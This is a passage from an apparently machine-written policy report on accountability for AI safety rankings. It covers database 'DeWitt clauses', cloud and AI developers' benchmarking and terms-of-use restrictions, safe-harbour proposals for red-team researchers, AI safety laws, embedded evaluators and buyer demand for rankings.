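| Who ran the ranking? | An accreditor | A group founded by buyers | A campaigning organisation |

The health plans are most like AI developers that decide whether to publish a benchmark score they already have. The hospitals are more like the companies in the AI Safety Index, because Leapfrog rated them without their consent. However, Leapfrog could use uniform federal data on most hospitals, while AI scorecards have to rely much more on what companies choose to publish.

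The Corporate Equality Index has the most in common with the AI Safety Index, because campaigning organisations run both and rate even the companies that don't answer their surveys. If a government came to see the Future of Life Institute as a political opponent, a developer that sells to that government might stop answering the survey even if its safety record was good. But HRC mainly scores how companies treat their own staff, while AI scorecards also cover risks to the public.

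The hospital figures probably overstate what an AI company would lose from a bad safety grade. A patient can't try out an operation beforehand and may fear dying at a hospital with an F. A business can test a model before buying it, and if someone uses that model to make a weapon, most of the victims will be people who had no part in choosing it.

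## Contracts, laws and buyers: what forbids testing and what requires it

A business can test an AI model before buying it, but its contract may forbid it from publishing the results. Database companies introduced such bans in the 1980s, after a university researcher compared their products without their permission. More recently, several governments have begun requiring AI developers to test their models, publish safety documents or submit to audits.

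### The DeWitt clause

In the early 1980s, David DeWitt and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin wrote the Wisconsin Benchmark to measure an experimental database they had built. They also ran it on commercial databases and published the results by name. Oracle's product did badly. In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt recalls that Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, called the head of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university refused.

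Oracle then forbade its customers to publish benchmark results without its consent. Many of its competitors copied the ban, which people in the industry call the DeWitt clause. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) lists Microsoft and Sybase among these competitors. IBM still had no such clause in 2002, according to DeWitt.

The benchmark seems to have changed the products as well as the contracts. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt recalls that naming the products started "benchmark wars". Each company published new figures with every release, competitors had to answer with their own, and customers began asking for results. The large speed differences he had found in 1983 gradually disappeared. DeWitt was judging his own work and had no comparison group, and databases would have become faster anyway. But the companies kept answering one another's figures, which shows that they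 took the ranking seriously.

He and his colleagues later produced two more benchmarks, for databases with many simultaneous users. To avoid another fight, they tested only one system with each. The companies ignored both benchmarks, and DeWitt came to regret the caution. The lack of named competitors may not be the only reason. Neither benchmark gave a single overall score, and the industry preferred one that did, called Datamation. Most companies ran only the part of Datamation that produced the score and skipped the other two, an early case of selective disclosure.

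### From a ban to a bargain

Cube, a software company whose product connects to many databases, reviewed suppliers' terms in June 2022. It listed ten suppliers that restricted benchmarks, including Oracle, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Some, such as Oracle, banned publishing results without consent, while others, such as Elastic, banned the testing itself. Cube argues that many people don't bother to test a product if they can't publish the results. This is plausible but hard to verify, because tests that never took place can't easily be counted.

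Another four suppliers on Cube's list allowed a customer to publish results if the customer explained how to repeat the test and let the supplier test the customer's own products in return. One of them, Databricks, had dropped its ban in November 2021 during a public argument with a competitor, Snowflake. Databricks had just claimed a record on a standard test and said its system was 2.7 times faster than Snowflake's. Snowflake published different results for the same test. Databricks (2021) rightly called the DeWitt clause bad for customers and urged the whole industry to drop it, though the company also had a good result to advertise. Snowflake soon loosened its own terms.

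The large cloud companies now offer a similar bargain, which matters for AI because they sell access to models. In 2022 Google required customers to get written consent before publishing a result. Google Cloud has since removed that requirement, but customers must run the tests themselves. A bank therefore couldn't lend its account to a university that wanted to test Google's models. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers use outside testers.

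| Contract | May a customer publish test results? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server, 2022 | Only with written consent | The supplier can block an unfavourable result |
| Google Cloud, 2026 | Yes, if others can repeat the test and Google may test the customer's products | No outside testers, and no tests for a large cloud competitor without consent |
| AWS, 2026 | Yes, on similar conditions | No publication of results for beta or preview services |

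Requiring repeatable tests protects suppliers from careless or rigged comparisons, but it conflicts with keeping test questions secret. On a strict reading, both contracts would require a ranker to publish everything needed to repeat its test, including the questions. Artificial Analysis might break this rule if it ran its private tests through either cloud. Neither company seems to have enforced its terms this way against an AI ranker.

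The condition about testing in return places no burden on a university, which has no product to offer, but a competing AI developer would have to allow the same testing of its own models. The AWS rule on previews could be more useful to a company that wants to avoid a ranking. Customers may use their observations of a preview only for their own evaluation, so AWS could delay independent results by keeping a product in preview.

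### What AI developers forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for consumers in most countries outside Europe, contain no DeWitt clause and give users ownership of the replies they receive. But they forbid extracting data or replies automatically, so a ranker may not use a program to send thousands of questions to the ChatGPT website. Anthropic likewise bars automated access to its consumer services unless the user has Anthropic's explicit permission or an API key, a code that lets a program use the model directly.

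Most rankers can avoid this problem by paying for the API, which is covered by a separate contract. But the consumer product is harder to test, and it may behave differently from the API because it has its own instructions and filters. A researcher who wants to know how ChatGPT treats a distressed teenager, for example, may have to type the questions by hand or ask OpenAI for permission.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's contract for businesses and API users also had no ban on benchmarks. It did bar each side from using the other's name on its website or in marketing without written permission. Read literally, this could cover a leaderboard, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have treated it that way. Its launch post for GPT-6 Astra cites the model's score on Artificial Analysis' index. A newer version of the contract took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks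 changes in companies' terms.

Developers also forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. ConductAtlas quotes a clause of this kind from Anthropic's commercial terms. The clause is unlikely to affect an independent ranker, since scoring a model's replies doesn't create a competitor. It could be a problem for a developer that wanted to train its own model on replies it collected during a comparison.

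The more serious obstacle for safety rankings is that both OpenAI contracts forbid customers from bypassing safety measures. A coding benchmark doesn't need to do this, but an adversarial test such as AA-Safety-Adversarial consists almost entirely of attempts to do it. A developer that tolerates capability rankers could therefore still have grounds to close a safety ranker's account. This risk doesn't arise with open models.

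### Suspended accounts and the call for a safe harbour

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such terms were discouraging honest research. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. The paper's example comes from work by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, and Southen also co-wrote the paper. The case shows that suspension was a real risk, but not how often it happened. No AI developer seems to have publicly closed a leaderboard's account over a bad score.

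Fear of suspension can affect research even if companies seldom suspend anyone. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who studied milder faults instead of dangerous ones, or shared serious findings only with close contacts. They also report a strong impression that knowing employees at OpenAI helped people get into its researcher access programmes. They drew these observations from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, so the findings may not represent the field. But they had faced these obstacles in their own testing work.

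They asked developers for legal and technical protection, or "safe harbour". Legal protection would shield researchers from lawsuits if they worked in good faith and followed published rules for reporting faults. Technical protection would prevent their accounts from being suspended. An ordinary attacker could claim to be a researcher, so a developer might let universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to protect. It could instead offer a clear way to appeal a suspension.

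OpenAI's current consumer terms let users appeal against a suspension, but the rule against bypassing safety measures has no exception for research. Two later papers suggest that the wider problem remains. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that researchers who probe models still risk losing access, but it cites Longpre and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats legal protection as a term that an evaluator and a developer might negotiate in each agreement. The protection would cover only agreed methods, and negotiating it could make the agreement slower and more expensive, which would be harder for a small university team than for a large testing company.

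### Duties to test, publish or accept an audit

A developer can refuse a survey or close an account, but it legally has to comply with statutes. The four most important laws require different things.

| Law | What it requires of the largest developers | Does it require an outside audit? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models and document the results for regulators | No | August 2025 |
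| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Have an outside professional audit the handling of catastrophic risks every year | Yes | 2028 |

The penalties vary widely. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A large developer could easily afford the American fines, so it may worry more about bad publicity or losing government goodwill.

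The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the developer can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, so it doesn't have to follow the code's methods, but the Act still requires it to test.

Illinois has the strictest state law because it makes the audit itself compulsory. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares it with weaker laws in other states. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state approve organisations that check AI systems, but does not require developers to hire one. Connecticut has begun a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations, and Virginia has asked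 a commission to study the idea. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an outside assessment every six months.

None of these measures requires a developer to appear in a public ranking, unlike the rules in the Los Angeles cities that made restaurants display their grades. An auditor normally checks whether a company meets a set of requirements, which doesn't show whether the company did better than its competitors. Kalkar and colleagues also think an audit finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use. If auditors follow this advice, nobody could fairly combine their reports into a single list of the safest companies.

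Disclosure rules can still make a ranking harder to avoid, as law schools found when they boycotted U.S. News. SB 53 could help the AI Safety Index in the same way, because any developer it covers must publish a framework, which reviewers can read even if the developer doesn't answer their survey. The help is limited because each developer writes its own framework, whereas law schools all report the same figures in the same format.

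An audit can also expose a company to punishment for faults it might otherwise never have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes a safe harbour for the developers themselves. A company that found a violation through a systematic audit, reported it promptly and corrected it could receive a lower penalty or none, except in serious or dishonest cases. This would make an honest audit less risky, but regulators would have to prevent companies from using the safe harbour to excuse faults they already knew about.

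### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access much like an employee's. The evaluators would see models before release.

Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has since made an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. This is some progress, but it doesn't show that an evaluation has been completed. Kalkar and colleagues also mention disputes over whether evaluators may publish their findings, and doubts about whether evaluators will have enough time and information to do careful work. Most of the authors belong to organisations that work on independent evaluation, so they may benefit if governments demand more of it. Their concern about publication is still reasonable, because a developer that can stop an evaluator from publishing has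 much the same power as a database company with a DeWitt clause.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets a useful minimum standard. Evaluators should have full control over what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, avoid payments that depend on the result, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. Accenture may find it difficult to meet the condition on commercial ties, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its business clients. The partnership gives outsiders a reason to ask for the full findings, though it doesn't mean that Accenture's evaluators would be dishonest.

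Even a well-run scheme wouldn't produce a ranking by itself, because readers couldn't compare the results if Anthropic and OpenAI hired different evaluators who used different tests. The pledges are also voluntary, so either company could narrow the access or end the arrangement. Access under voluntary agreements can change quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Mythos 5.1.

### Do buyers and investors use the rankings?

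DeWitt's benchmark put pressure on database companies because customers wanted to see the results. If AI buyers ignore a safety ranking, a developer near the bottom loses little. There is little evidence that buyers use such rankings. The Foundation Model Transparency Index reports accounts of some customers asking developers about transparency, but these don't show that customers choose a supplier by its score.

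Opinion polls are even weaker evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. The poll doesn't show that people would pay more for a model with a better grade or stop using one with an F. They may want the government to set a minimum standard because they don't want to compare models themselves.

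Businesses may also get reassurance privately. OpenAI's May 2025 contract let business customers request the company's latest security audit report once a year, but required them to keep it confidential. A bank could therefore check OpenAI's security without consulting a public scorecard, but couldn't share what it learned with smaller buyers. The reports covered the security of OpenAI's services, so the bank couldn't use them to find out whether a model would help somebody make a weapon.

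Other buyers have less information. Kalkar and colleagues note that businesses using AI built by others rarely get what they need from the developer to test it properly in their own setting. They therefore have good reason to want independent rankings, but a general score may not cover what they need to know. A hospital, for example, needs to know how a model handles its own patients' records, while the AI Safety Index grades the developer on matters such as whistleblowing.

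There seems to be no good public evidence that insurers set premiums by AI safety rankings or that investors use them to decide what to invest in. Such evidence would be fairly easy to recognise. A government tender might exclude models below a certain AILuminate grade, an insurer might charge a business less for using a highly ranked model, or a lender might make a minimum score a condition of a loan. With any of these, a developer could compare the financial cost of a low rank with the cost of improving its models or staying out of the ranking.
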